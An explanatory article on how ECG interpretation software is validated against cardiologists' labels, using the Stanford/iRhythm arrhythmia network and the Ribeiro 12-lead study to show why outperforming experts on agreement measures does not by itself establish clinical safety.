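# Validating ECG software against cardiologists' labels: what expert agreement shows about safety and what it leaves untested

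## ECG recordings, expert labels and the measures used in validation

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find abnormal heart rhythms, signs of a heart attack and other conditions. For the first half-century of its use, people read every tracing by eye. Attempts to automate the reading began in the late 1950s, and commercial programs followed in the early 1970s (Corabian 2002, *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, a review for a Canadian health research foundation). Older programs mostly apply rules that encode expert reasoning. Many newer ones are neural networks, which learn to classify ECGs from large numbers of examples that people have labelled.

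Developers often test ECG software by comparing its output with cardiologists' labels, and some report that it did better than cardiologists. Whether such a result shows that the software is more accurate than the experts is a separate question from whether it shows that the software is safe to use, but both depend on what the recording contains, who wrote the labels and how the scores are calculated.

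### What the recording shows

A normal heartbeat starts in the sinus node, a small group of cells in the wall of the right atrium. From there, an electrical signal spreads through the atria (the two upper chambers), passes through the atrioventricular node and reaches the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. On the tracing, the P wave marks activation of the atria. The QRS complex, a tall narrow spike, marks activation of the ventricles, and the T wave marks their electrical recovery. A reader looks at the shape of these waves, the spacing between beats and whether each P wave leads to a QRS complex.

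A lead records the heart's electrical activity as the voltage between two points on the body, one of which may be an average of several electrodes. The standard hospital recording uses ten electrodes on the limbs and chest to produce 12 leads, usually for ten seconds. Corabian notes that a resting ECG can miss severe abnormalities, and that people with different underlying heart conditions can produce the same pattern. Interpretation therefore draws on the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history. A person or program given only the tracing lacks this information.

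A ten-second recording can also miss a rhythm that comes and goes, so doctors use an ambulatory ECG, which runs for days or weeks while the patient goes about ordinary life. Steinberg, Varma and colleagues (2017) estimated in *2017 ISHNE‐HRS expert consensus statement on ambulatory ECG and external cardiac monitoring/telemetry* that one or two days of recording yields a diagnosis in 10–15% of patients with palpitations, compared with 70–85% for one to four weeks.

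Many ambulatory devices are adhesive patches that record a single lead from two closely spaced electrodes, which gives a poorer signal than a standard 12-lead ECG. The waves are smaller, and one lead cannot show where in the heart an arrhythmia (an abnormal rhythm) starts. Movement, loose contacts and muscle activity can also produce deflections that look like an arrhythmia. With several leads, a reader can usually recognise these because the normal beats continue undisturbed in another lead, but a single-lead patch has no other lead to check. Steinberg and colleagues warn against treating ambulatory recordings as interchangeable with standard ones, so a good result on 12-lead hospital ECGs cannot be assumed to hold for patches, or vice versa.

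At 70 beats a minute, a 14-day patch recording holds about 1.4 million beats, far more than a cardiologist could inspect one by one. The *2021 ISHNE/ HRS/ EHRA/ APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*, from four heart-rhythm societies, describes the usual process. The patient returns the patch to the manufacturer, a proprietary algorithm analyses the data, technicians review the possible arrhythmias, and a report goes to the doctor. The algorithm therefore largely determines which parts of the recording a person looks at.

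### Three rhythms and the cost of missing them

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria fire chaotically and stop contracting effectively. In their 2023 guideline, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) list three ECG features of AF: irregular intervals between QRS complexes, no distinct P waves, and irregular atrial activity. They add that the diagnosis always requires visual confirmation, whatever device made the recording, so a human reading is part of how AF is diagnosed.

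AF often causes no symptoms, but clots can form in the poorly contracting atria and travel to the brain. According to ACC/AHA, people with AF have 2.4 times the risk of stroke and five times the risk of heart failure of people without it. Anticoagulant drugs reduce the stroke risk, but patients with undetected AF do not get them.

Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a run of three or more beats that start in the ventricles, at more than 100 a minute. It accounts for most sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, according to *Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026) in the online medical reference StatPearls. VT can deprive the heart muscle of blood and degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, according to OpenAnesthesia's *ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation*. In fibrillation, the ventricles quiver and pump almost nothing. VT appears on an ECG as a fast series of wide QRS complexes.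 Some less dangerous rhythms from the upper chambers also produce wide complexes, and they can be hard to distinguish from VT on a recording with few leads.

Atrioventricular (AV) block is impaired conduction between the atria and the ventricles, and its grades differ greatly in importance. In first-degree block, every signal reaches the ventricles, but late. In second-degree block, some signals fail to reach them. The delay lengthens before a beat drops out in Mobitz type I second-degree block, while in Mobitz type II beats drop out without this lengthening. In third-degree, or complete, block, no signals reach the ventricles.

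Patients with first-degree or Mobitz type I block generally need no treatment, according to StatPearls. Mobitz type II typically progresses to complete block, sometimes suddenly, leaving the ventricles to beat at their own rate of 20 to 40 beats a minute, and this rhythm may fail. The MSD Manuals' *Atrioventricular Block* recommends a pacemaker unless the cause is temporary or reversible. Complete block can be fatal without prompt treatment, according to a StatPearls (2024) article. A test that pools all grades under one "AV block" label could give a high score to software that detects the harmless grades and misses the rest.

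False alarms can also harm patients. Steinberg and colleagues write that misreading an ambulatory ECG can lead to the wrong medication, unnecessary cardiac catheterization and device implantation. They consider missing a genuine arrhythmia potentially more serious than misreading an artifact.

### Labels and the three roles in a study

An annotation labels a whole recording ("AF present"), a stretch of rhythm with a start and an end ("AF from 02:14 to 02:31"), or a single beat ("premature ventricular beat"). The kind needed depends on the clinical question. For example, measuring the share of time a patient spends in AF requires the start and end of every episode.

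The choice also changes how much an error affects the score. A 14-day recording might contain a single run of VT, lasting eight seconds at 150 beats a minute, or 20 beats. Software that labels those 20 beats as normal and all the others correctly gets more than 99.99% of the beats right. But if the same software is scored on whether it finds VT in the recording, it gets the recording wrong.

In a study that compares software with experts, the software under test labels each recording. The study scores that label against a reference label, which is the reference standard's answer for that recording and may be wrong. Comparison readers are clinicians or technicians who read the same recordings, and the study scores their readings against the same reference labels.

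The reference label is often a committee label, which several cardiologists reach by discussing the recording. The same study may also compare individual cardiologists' labels with the committee's. If the software "outperforms cardiologists" in such a study, its labels matched the committee's more closely than the individual cardiologists' labels did.

Comparing software with cardiologists' labels measures agreement, meaning how often the two give the same label. Statistics such as kappa adjust agreement for matches that would occur by chance. Accuracy is how often a label matches the patient's true condition, so agreement with a committee measures accuracy only to the extent that the committee is right. Some studies avoid this dependence by using an ECG-independent standard, meaning a diagnosis from ultrasound, a catheter or an implanted device.

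### The measures, from one table

Suppose a study has 1,000 recordings, and 100 of them have the reference label AF. The software gives each recording a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score indicates a higher estimated likelihood of AF. All the counts here are invented.

| Software's score | Reference label: AF | Reference label: no AF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 70 | 9 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 20 | 36 |
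| Below 0.5 | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The software reports AF when a recording's score reaches a threshold that someone has to choose. At a threshold of 0.5, it reports AF in 135 recordings. Of these, 90 are true positives, where the reference label is also AF, and 45 are false positives. The 10 AF recordings that score below the threshold are false negatives, and the remaining 855 recordings are true negatives. The usual measures are calculated from these four counts, and a stricter threshold of 0.8 changes all of them.

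| Measure | Definition | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of AF recordings that the software reports as AF | 90/100 = 90% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Specificity | Share of recordings without AF that it reports as free of AF | 855/900 = 95% | 891/900 = 99% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of its AF reports that match the reference | 90/135 = 67% | 70/79 = 89% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of its "no AF" reports that match the reference | 855/865 = 99% | 891/921 = 97% |
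| F1 score | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The F1 score is 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value, divided by the sum of the two. In counts, it is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, which gives 180/235 at the lower threshold. The formula gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives and does not include true negatives. In the example, someone choosing a threshold by F1 alone would pick the stricter one, because it raises F1 slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78, even though it increases the number of missed AF recordings from 10 to 30.

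The simplest measure is the share of all recordings on which the software and the reference match. At the lower threshold it is 94.5%, but a program that never reports AF would score 90%.

Positive predictive value and F1 also depend on how common the condition is among the test recordings. If sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 95%, but only 100 of 10,000 recordings show AF, the software finds 90 of them and produces 495 false positives. Its positive predictive value drops to 15% and its F1 score to 0.26. If researchers used an enriched test set, in which they deliberately made rare conditions more common than in practice, both measures therefore need to be recalculated for how common the condition is in a clinic before they apply there.

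The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity), and the area under it (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. In the example, sensitivity is 70% at a 1% false positive rate and 90% at 5%. Straight lines from (0%, 0%) through these two points to (100%, 100%) give an area of about 0.94. This means that a randomly chosen AF recording scores higher than a randomly chosen non-AF recording about 94% of the time, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. However, a clinic has to run the software at one threshold, and the AUC alone is not enough to determine how many patients the software would miss there.

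### Performance claims and safety claims

Everything in those tables supports a performance claim, which is that the software matched the labels at a given rate on these recordings. A safety claim is that the risk of harm in a stated use is acceptable, and it requires terms that the tables do not contain.

Harm to a patient means injury or damage to health. IEC's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to AAMI's *Medical devices* (2019), the American edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management.

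ECG software seldom injures anyone directly. The hazard is wrong, late or missing information, which causes harm only through what people then do or fail to do. A false "no AF" result leads to a stroke if no one else catches the error, the patient goes without anticoagulants and a clot forms. Sensitivity measures how often the software detects AF when it is present, not how likely those later events are. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from an international forum of device regulators, notes that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1 where this helps, which means assuming that the wrong output occurs and then estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be.

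The same 90% sensitivity can carry quite different risks, depending on how the software is used. If a hospital uses the invented AF software as a second opinion on tracings that a cardiologist also reads in full, a missed case affects the patient only if the cardiologist misses it too or drops a correct reading because the software disagreed. If a patch service runs the same software at the same threshold and its technicians look only at the recordings it flags, nobody reviews the 10 it misses.

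There is also no general threshold for acceptable risk. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify levels. It also does not cover decisions to use a device in a particular clinical procedure, which require weighing the remaining risks against the expected benefits.

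## The Stanford study that reported a network outperforming cardiologists

*Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rajpurkar, Hannun et al., 2017) described a neural network that diagnoses arrhythmias from single-lead ECGs "better than a cardiologist". The preprint came from a team at Stanford University and iRhythm, which makes the Zio patch monitor. In January 2019, the same five researchers and two others published a larger version of the study in Nature Medicine, *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms* (Hannun, Rajpurkar et al., 2019). They trained the network on more recordings, and it again scored higher than the average cardiologist. They also published scores for each rhythm and released the test recordings, so outsiders can examine the choices behind the claim.

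### Training on technicians' labels

The recordings came from adults who wore a Zio patch between January 2013 and March 2017. They wore it for a median of 13 days, but the researchers used only 30-second excerpts. The 2019 training set had 91,232 excerpts from 53,549 patients, up from 64,121 excerpts and 29,163 patients in the preprint. One certified ECG technician labelled each excerpt, marking where every rhythm began and ended.

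The network takes in the raw signal, at 200 measurements a second, and outputs one rhythm label for every 256 measurements, or 1.28 seconds, so a 30-second recording gets 23 labels. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its labels come closer to the technicians'. Nobody programmed rules about P waves or QRS complexes, and the network received no information about the patient's age, sex or symptoms.

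The 2019 network assigns one of 12 labels: ten arrhythmias, sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm) and noise (a signal too poor to read). The AF label includes atrial flutter, a related but more regular rhythm. The AV block label covers only Mobitz type II and complete block. Mobitz type I has a separate label under its other name, Wenckebach, so the study does not group the harmless grades of block with the dangerous ones.

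Among the other labels, bigeminy means that every second beat comes early, and trigeminy means that every third does. An ectopic atrial rhythm starts in the atria but outside the sinus node, and a junctional rhythm starts in or near the AV node. Supraventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles. Idioventricular rhythm starts in the ventricles, as VT does, but runs at less than 100 beats a minute.

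### Nine cardiologists in two roles

The test set had 328 recordings, each from a different patient, and none of these patients appeared in the training data. The researchers selected them using iRhythm's clinical reports, in which a technician had reviewed the rhythms marked by an earlier algorithm. For each rhythm, they picked patients at random from those who had it, then took 30 seconds in which it occurred. The test set was enriched, because Hannun and colleagues sought equal numbers for each rhythm and roughly 20 or more examples of each, according to their reporting summary.

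Nine cardiologists, eight of them electrophysiologists, who specialise in heart rhythm, labelled the test recordings. The researchers divided them into three committees of three. Each committee discussed a third of the recordings and agreed on reference labels. The other six cardiologists labelled the same recordings individually for comparison. Each cardiologist therefore helped set the reference labels for one third of the recordings and was scored individually on the other two thirds.

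The two papers seem to share most of their test recordings. The preprint reports 336 recordings from 328 patients. The 2019 paper gives a total of 328, but it assigns 112 recordings to each of three committees, which adds up to 336. The cardiologists' average scores for VT and for idioventricular rhythm are also identical in both papers to three decimal places. The 2019 paper therefore tests a retrained network on much the same recordings and does not independently confirm the preprint's results.

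The individual cardiologists often disagreed. Hannun and colleagues compared them in pairs at each 1.28-second interval and found that two readers gave the same rhythm 72.8% of the time. Two conflicting labels cannot both be right, so the disagreement also limits how accurate the cardiologists can have been on average. The researchers suggest that human error, missing context, short recordings and the use of a single lead may explain it.

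### The scores, rhythm by rhythm

Hannun and colleagues scored the readings in two ways. The stricter method compares the labels at every interval, while the other compares only which rhythms appear anywhere in the 30 seconds. If the committee marks VT from second 10 to second 16 and the network marks it from second 12 to second 16, the network gets full credit under the second method but loses a point or two under the first because it marked the start late.

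Other authors usually quote the whole-recording scores, an average F1 of 0.837 for the network and 0.780 for the cardiologists. Interval by interval, the network scored 0.807 and the cardiologists 0.753.

The F1 columns below use the whole-recording method. For the sensitivity columns, the researchers set the network's threshold for each rhythm so that its specificity matched the cardiologists' average.

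| Rhythm | F1, network | F1, average cardiologist | Sensitivity, network | Sensitivity, average cardiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF or atrial flutter | 0.831 | 0.686 | 86.1% | 71.0% |
| AV block (Mobitz II or complete) | 0.808 | 0.761 | 85.8% | 73.1% |
| Bigeminy | 0.870 | 0.853 | 92.1% | 82.9% |
| Ectopic atrial rhythm | 0.596 | 0.536 | 44.5% | 38.0% |
| Idioventricular rhythm | 0.818 | 0.720 | 86.7% | 61.1% |
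| Junctional rhythm | 0.789 | 0.679 | 72.9% | 63.4% |
| Noise | 0.761 | 0.685 | 80.3% | 74.9% |
| Sinus rhythm | 0.933 | 0.910 | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 0.693 | 0.564 | 48.7% | 40.8% |
| Trigeminy | 0.864 | 0.812 | 96.1% | 83.2% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 0.681 | 0.769 | 70.2% | 65.2% |
| Wenckebach (Mobitz I) | 0.780 | 0.738 | 65.1% | 54.1% |
| Average, weighted by frequency | 0.837 | 0.780 | | |

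The network had a higher F1 than the cardiologists for 11 of the 12 labels, and higher sensitivity for all 12 at the same specificity. If every label counts equally, the average F1 is 0.785 for the network and 0.726 for the cardiologists, nearly the same gap as between the weighted averages.

The network sometimes performed poorly even where it did better than the cardiologists. At the matched specificity, it missed more than half of the ectopic atrial rhythm and more than half of the supraventricular tachycardia, and the cardiologists missed even more of both.

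The size of the network's lead also depends on how the researchers group the rhythms. The preprint scored Mobitz II and complete block separately, and the network led by 0.127 and 0.167. The 2019 paper combined them under one label, and the lead was 0.047. Confusing the two no longer counted as an error, and the merger raised the cardiologists' score above both of their earlier ones. When the paper combined AF and flutter, however, the network's lead grew from 0.123 and 0.033 to 0.145. Retraining probably explains part of the change in the network's scores, but not the change in the cardiologists'.

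Hannun and colleagues give confidence intervals for the network's AUC, which averaged 0.977, but not for the F1 scores. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* points out this omission. It matters most for the scores on individual rhythms, because with around 20 examples of each, one or two recordings can noticeably change a score.

### Ventricular tachycardia and the seven relabelled recordings

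VT was the one label on which the network's whole-recording F1 was lower than the cardiologists', at 0.681 against 0.769. Yet the network missed less of it. Its sensitivity was 94.1%, and the average cardiologist's was 78.4%. (The 70.2% in the table comes from a stricter threshold, and apparently from scoring individual intervals.)

False positives lowered the network's F1. An F1 of 0.681 with a sensitivity of 94.1% implies a positive predictive value of about 53%, compared with roughly 75% for the cardiologists, so the committee disagreed with nearly half of the network's VT reports. F1 weighs false positives and missed cases equally, so it doesn't show which pattern of errors is better for patients.

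The researchers then looked at the 16 recordings that the network had wrongly reported as VT. The committee had labeled ten of them idioventricular rhythm, the slower counterpart of VT. Seven of those ten contained stretches at 100 beats a minute or more, and the other three came close to that rate. Most of the remaining recordings showed AF with wide QRS complexes, which can look like VT.

Hannun and colleagues recalculated the F1 with those seven recordings counted as VT, and it rose to 0.82. The arithmetic is easy to follow. A sensitivity of 94.1% fits 16 VT recordings found out of 17. Relabelling turns seven false positives into true positives, which leaves 23 true positives, nine false positives and one miss, and 46/56 is 0.82. (The published counts do not fully reconcile. The paper describes only 15 of the 16 errors, and 16 false positives would have made the original F1 0.65.)

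The relabelling is reasonable by the researchers' own definition of VT, but it is weaker as evidence that the network beat the cardiologists. The researchers compared the network's new score of 0.82 with the cardiologists' old score of 0.769, rounded to 0.77, although the new reference labels should have changed the cardiologists' scores too. The review also started from the network's apparent errors, which tends to favour the software. Its more lasting result is that the researchers themselves found committee labels they were willing to overturn for one of the most dangerous rhythms in the set.

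### Choices that shaped the comparison

The same nine cardiologists wrote the reference labels by discussion in groups of three and averaged 0.780 against those labels when reading alone. Part of their shortfall may come from working alone, because in a discussion one cardiologist can point out a P wave that another has overlooked. The network also worked alone, so the comparison is fair as a test of single readers. But a cardiologist can ask a colleague about a puzzling tracing, and the study did not test that.

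All the readers saw 30 seconds from one lead, with no clinical context. This restriction did little to disadvantage the network, which could not use a patient's history. A cardiologist reading a patch report can normally look at the hours around an episode and consider why the patient is wearing the monitor. The study therefore compares the network with cardiologists who lacked some of their usual information.

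The "average cardiologist" is a composite of all nine cardiologists, because a different group of six served as comparison readers for each third of the recordings. Hannun and colleagues plot the individual readers but tabulate only the averages. A network can beat such an average and still do worse than the best reader.

At least one design choice worked against the network, which was trained on technicians' labels but tested against cardiologists' labels. The researchers note that any systematic difference between the two groups' labels would have lowered its score, though they used common annotation rules to limit such differences.

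iRhythm paid for the annotation, employed two of the seven authors and retained a third as a consultant. According to the paper, the data analysis was independent of the company.

### From "better than" to "similar to"

The journal paper makes a weaker claim than the preprint. Its abstract reports that the network's F1 exceeded the cardiologists', but concludes that the network's performance was "similar to that of cardiologists". It describes benefits, such as fewer misdiagnoses and faster sorting of urgent cases, that could follow if the approach is "confirmed in clinical settings".

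Hannun and colleagues do not expect the F1 scores from this enriched set to hold in the broader population, and they note that the test set was too small for much analysis by age or sex. They did not test the network on 12-lead ECGs, and they warn that running it over a long recording would produce a nontrivial number of false positives. In some disputed recordings, they could not tell whether the committee or the network was right.

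In the Stanford study, the network tended to confuse the same pairs of rhythms as the cardiologists did, such as junctional rhythm and sinus rhythm. If the two also err on the same recordings, a cardiologist who uses the network as a second opinion will catch fewer mistakes than if their errors were independent. Similar confusion patterns do not prove that they err on the same recordings, since they could make the same kinds of error on different ones.

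Others have reported the result with varying care. The trade publication MobiHealthNews stayed close to the paper's wording in *Stanford, iRhythm's deep neural network matches cardiologists at arrhythmia classification*. The review article *Revolutionizing electrocardiography* presents the study under the heading "AI outperforms expert cardiologists" and describes the recordings as standard ECGs, although they came from a single-lead patch. On its product page, *Delivering Advanced AI to Cardiac Monitoring*, iRhythm calls its algorithm "clinically proven to be as accurate as cardiologists", citing internal data, regulatory clearances and the 2019 paper, which left confirmation in clinical settings to future work.

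### Later uses of the network and its test set

Hannun and colleagues trained a new network with the same design on recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge, a public competition to classify short ECGs. It reached an average F1 of 0.83 over four classes, close to the best entries. This result shows that the design works on other data, but it doesn't test the network they had compared with cardiologists.

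Other researchers have reused the study's materials without re-testing its network. *CLOCS* (2020), which presents a method for training networks on heart signals, uses the 328 patients as a small dataset for new models, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (2024) copies the committee design with different cardiologists. Three set the reference labels for 523 ECGs, and four others served as comparison readers. The team removed any label on which the committee could not agree, which probably makes the test easier for both the model and the comparison readers, because the disputed cases are likely to be the hard ones.

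The study's code is public, but access to the training data requires iRhythm's permission. An outside group can therefore build a network of the same design but cannot independently reproduce the original. The 2026 electrophysiology review concludes that independent prospective validation "remains limited". According to the review, the network matched cardiologists under test conditions, and approached or exceeded them on some tasks, but the study does not show that it outperforms them in routine practice.

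The commercial algorithm has also changed. The protocol for a British screening trial, *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, cites the scores of 0.837 and 0.780 as validation of the iRhythm software the trial used. But it states that the software detects 13 arrhythmias, whereas the 2019 network had labels for ten. Innolitics' *ZEUS Platform (FG0501US)* (2026), a copy of the US clearance documents for iRhythm's current software, names later versions of the algorithm and lists ventricular fibrillation among the rhythms they detect. The preprint states that its network did not detect ventricular fibrillation, and the 2019 paper has no label for it. The published scores therefore describe an earlier network, and the current versions need separate evidence.

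### Five premises between the score and safety

Suppose a hospital learns that the network outperformed cardiologists and concludes that it is safe to use on patients' patch recordings. Neither paper draws that conclusion. To get there from the F1 scores, the hospital would need at least five premises:

1. The labels are right. For each test recording, the committee's label matches the rhythm the patient actually had.
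2. A higher score means higher accuracy. The network scored above the cardiologists because it identified patients' rhythms better, and not because of the way the study chose, restricted or averaged the human readers.
3. The test recordings represent patients in use. Results on selected 30-second excerpts carry over to complete recordings from the people the hospital will monitor, with their own mix of common and rare rhythms.
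4. The score weighs errors by harm. A higher average F1 means less injury to patients, even though the formula has no term for the difference between missing VT and missing bigeminy.
5. Performance alone predicts performance in clinicians' hands. The network produced its scores without human help. In use, technicians and doctors see its output, and they may correct its errors, overlook them or abandon a correct reading of their own.

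If all five hold, they support the conclusion that relying on the network would cause no more harm than relying on one cardiologist reading alone. The hospital would still have to decide whether that level of risk is acceptable for its patients. If any is false, the software may still be safe, but the hospital would need other evidence to show it.

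## How cardiologists' readings become reference labels, and how far cardiologists agree

The first of the five premises is that the labels are right. Researchers can rarely check this directly, because in most studies they have only the tracing. They usually try to make the labels more reliable by adding readers, which helps less if the readers make the same mistakes.

### Four ways of making a reference label

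The cheapest method is to have one person read each recording, which is how technicians labeled the Stanford training set. With no second reader, that person's mistakes go into the dataset unnoticed.

In a majority vote, several people read each recording separately, and the label most of them give becomes the reference label. Suppose three readers decide whether a recording shows AF, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the recordings, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of the recordings and wrong on 10.4%, about half the 20% error rate of a single reader.

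If the three readers always err on the same recordings, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single reader. Real readers probably fall somewhere in between. For example, if all three misread the noisiest 10% of recordings and err independently on the rest, each can still be right 80% of the time overall, while the majority is right 86.9% of the time. Voting can even make labels worse. If each reader gets a difficult type of recording right only 40% of the time, and they err independently, the majority gets it right 35% of the time.

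The rate at which readers agree does not show how accurate they are. If two readers are each right on 80% of recordings and make their errors independently, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will give the same yes-or-no answer on 68%. If they make all the same errors, they will agree on every recording but still be right on only 80%.

Another method uses two readers and an adjudicator who decides only the recordings on which the readers disagree. The same invented readers would disagree on 32% of recordings. If the adjudicator is right on 80% of those, overall accuracy rises to 89.6%, the same as with a vote, and the adjudicator reads only about a third as many recordings as a full third reader would. If the adjudicator picks between the two readings at random, accuracy stays at 80%. The adjudicator never sees the 4% of recordings on which both readers make the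 same mistake.

The Stanford reference labels came from committee discussion, in which one reader can persuade two others who would have outvoted them. But a senior or insistent member can also talk the other two out of a correct answer. Unless the researchers keep everyone's first answer, later users of the dataset cannot tell which labels were contested.

| Method | Who settles a disagreement | Accuracy on a yes-or-no question, if each reader is right 80% of the time and errs independently |
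|---|---|---|
| One reader | No disagreement can arise | 80% |
| Majority vote of three | The two who agree | 89.6% |
| Two readers and an adjudicator | The adjudicator | 89.6%, or 80% if the adjudicator picks at random |
| Committee discussion | The whole group | Depends on who persuades whom |

Less common approaches include statistical models that estimate each reader's accuracy without a known true answer. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025) uses another, keeping every label that any reader gave as a candidate and assuming the right one is among them.

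### An early example: the MIT-BIH database

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital first distributed their arrhythmia database in 1980. According to *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005), it was the first generally available collection of standard recordings for testing arrhythmia detectors. The database, which researchers still use, holds 48 two-lead ambulatory excerpts from 47 people, each about half an hour long.

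Mark and Olson (1980), in the database's printed directory, describe the labelling. A simple program found the heartbeats and marked them all as normal. The team then printed two identical 150-foot paper charts of each recording, with the program's marks in the margin. Two cardiologists worked on the charts independently, adding beats that the program had missed, deleting false ones, relabelling the abnormal beats and marking the rhythms. A computer compared the two sets of labels beat by beat and printed another chart highlighting the discrepancies, which the team resolved by consensus. Finally, an auditing program listed the longest and shortest gaps between beats in each recording, since a missed or false beat would produce an unusual gap.

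In this procedure, the cardiologists read separately and discuss only the beats they disagree on. The starting label is a weakness because a cardiologist who overlooks an abnormal beat leaves it marked "normal." If both overlook it, their charts match and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

The team kept correcting the labels after release. In the first eight years, it changed 16 of roughly 109,000 beat labels. It also relabeled every beat in one recording that showed left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the left ventricle that widens the QRS complex. These beats had all been labeled normal. The team revised the rhythm labels more heavily, because early copies had none for bigeminy, trigeminy or paced rhythm. The same program could therefore get different scores on an early copy and a later one.

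PhysioNet, the online archive that hosts the European ST-T Database, describes a similar procedure for it, with the added precaution that neither of the two cardiologists belonged to the research group that supplied the recording.

Some later projects use software to choose which labels to check again. *The Future AI in Healthcare* (2020) describes how the organisers of the PhysioNet Challenges look for recordings on which the competitors' programs disagree most, then ask several experts to relabel them. *Classification of Single-lead Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports that in the 2017 challenge on single-lead ECGs, disagreement among experts led to a relabelling that raised the share of training recordings marked as noisy from 0.5% to 3.3% (from about 40 recordings to about 280). Searching for disagreement among programs finds doubtful labels efficiently, but it misses any recording that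 all the programs misread in the same way.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of labels that match, can be very high for a rare rhythm even when the readers seldom find it in the same recordings. If two cardiologists read 1,000 recordings and each marks the rhythm in 20, but only 10 of those are the same, their raw agreement is still 98%.

| | Second reader: present | Second reader: absent |
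|---|---|---|
| First reader: present | 10 | 10 |
| First reader: absent | 10 | 970 |

The two cardiologists agree on 980 of the 1,000 recordings, or 98%. Most of that agreement comes from recordings that neither marked, and two people who each marked 20 recordings at random would agree almost as often. On average, both would mark 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the recordings and both would leave 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% unmarked, so chance alone would produce 96.08% agreement.

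Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two readers.

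If the rhythm were common, the same number of disagreements would give a much higher kappa. If each cardiologist marked 500 recordings and 490 of those were marked by both, raw agreement would again be 98%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.96. Comparing kappas from two studies can therefore mislead unless the condition was about equally common in both. The usual verbal scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect", does not adjust for how common the condition is.

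The effect also appears in real data. In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues (2024) compared two cardiologists' independent readings of ECGs from SAFER, a British screening study. On ECGs that an algorithm had flagged as possible atrial fibrillation, the two agreed 82.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. On the unflagged ECGs they agreed 92.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.23. Hibbitt and colleagues describe agreement as lower on the unflagged ECGs, but this is true only of kappa.

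Two readers who make identical mistakes still have a kappa of 1.

### Ribeiro and colleagues: two cardiologists, an adjudicator and a program

Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, trained a network on about 2.3 million ECGs from a public telehealth service in Minas Gerais, Brazil, to detect six abnormalities: AF, first-degree AV block, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, sinus bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the sinus node) and sinus tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the same node). They tested it on 827 tracings, each from a different patient.

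Two certified cardiologists labelled the test tracings independently. Any diagnosis they shared became the reference label, and if they disagreed, a third senior specialist who knew both answers decided. Two cardiology residents, two emergency residents and two medical students also read the test set for comparison, with each pair dividing the tracings equally between them.

Kappa between the two cardiologists ranged from 0.741 for first-degree AV block to 0.964 for left bundle branch block. Because the conditions were rare in the test set, these values may look more reassuring than they are. The estimates below convert them into numbers of disputed tracings, assuming that each cardiologist made a diagnosis about as often as it appears in the final labels. The error counts are calculated from the published sensitivities and positive predictive values.

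| Abnormality | Tracings with this reference label | Kappa | Disputed tracings (estimate) | Network's errors | Cardiology residents' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree AV block | 28 | 0.741 | 14 | 6 | 11 |
| Right bundle branch block | 34 | 0.955 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Left bundle branch block | 30 | 0.964 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sinus bradycardia | 16 | 0.844 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AF | 13 | 0.831 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
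| Sinus tachycardia | 36 | 0.902 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

For first-degree AV block, the senior specialist probably decided about 14 tracings, and the network made only five fewer errors than the residents, so a few different rulings could have widened or removed its lead. The specialist also knew the first two answers, so the third reading was not independent. Knowing them may have helped the specialist focus on the point in dispute, or encouraged the specialist to defer to one of the two colleagues.

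Ribeiro and colleagues write in their abstract that the network outperformed cardiology residents, but in the discussion they write that their statistical tests do not give them enough confidence to assert this. They attribute the uncertainty to the small number of abnormal tracings.

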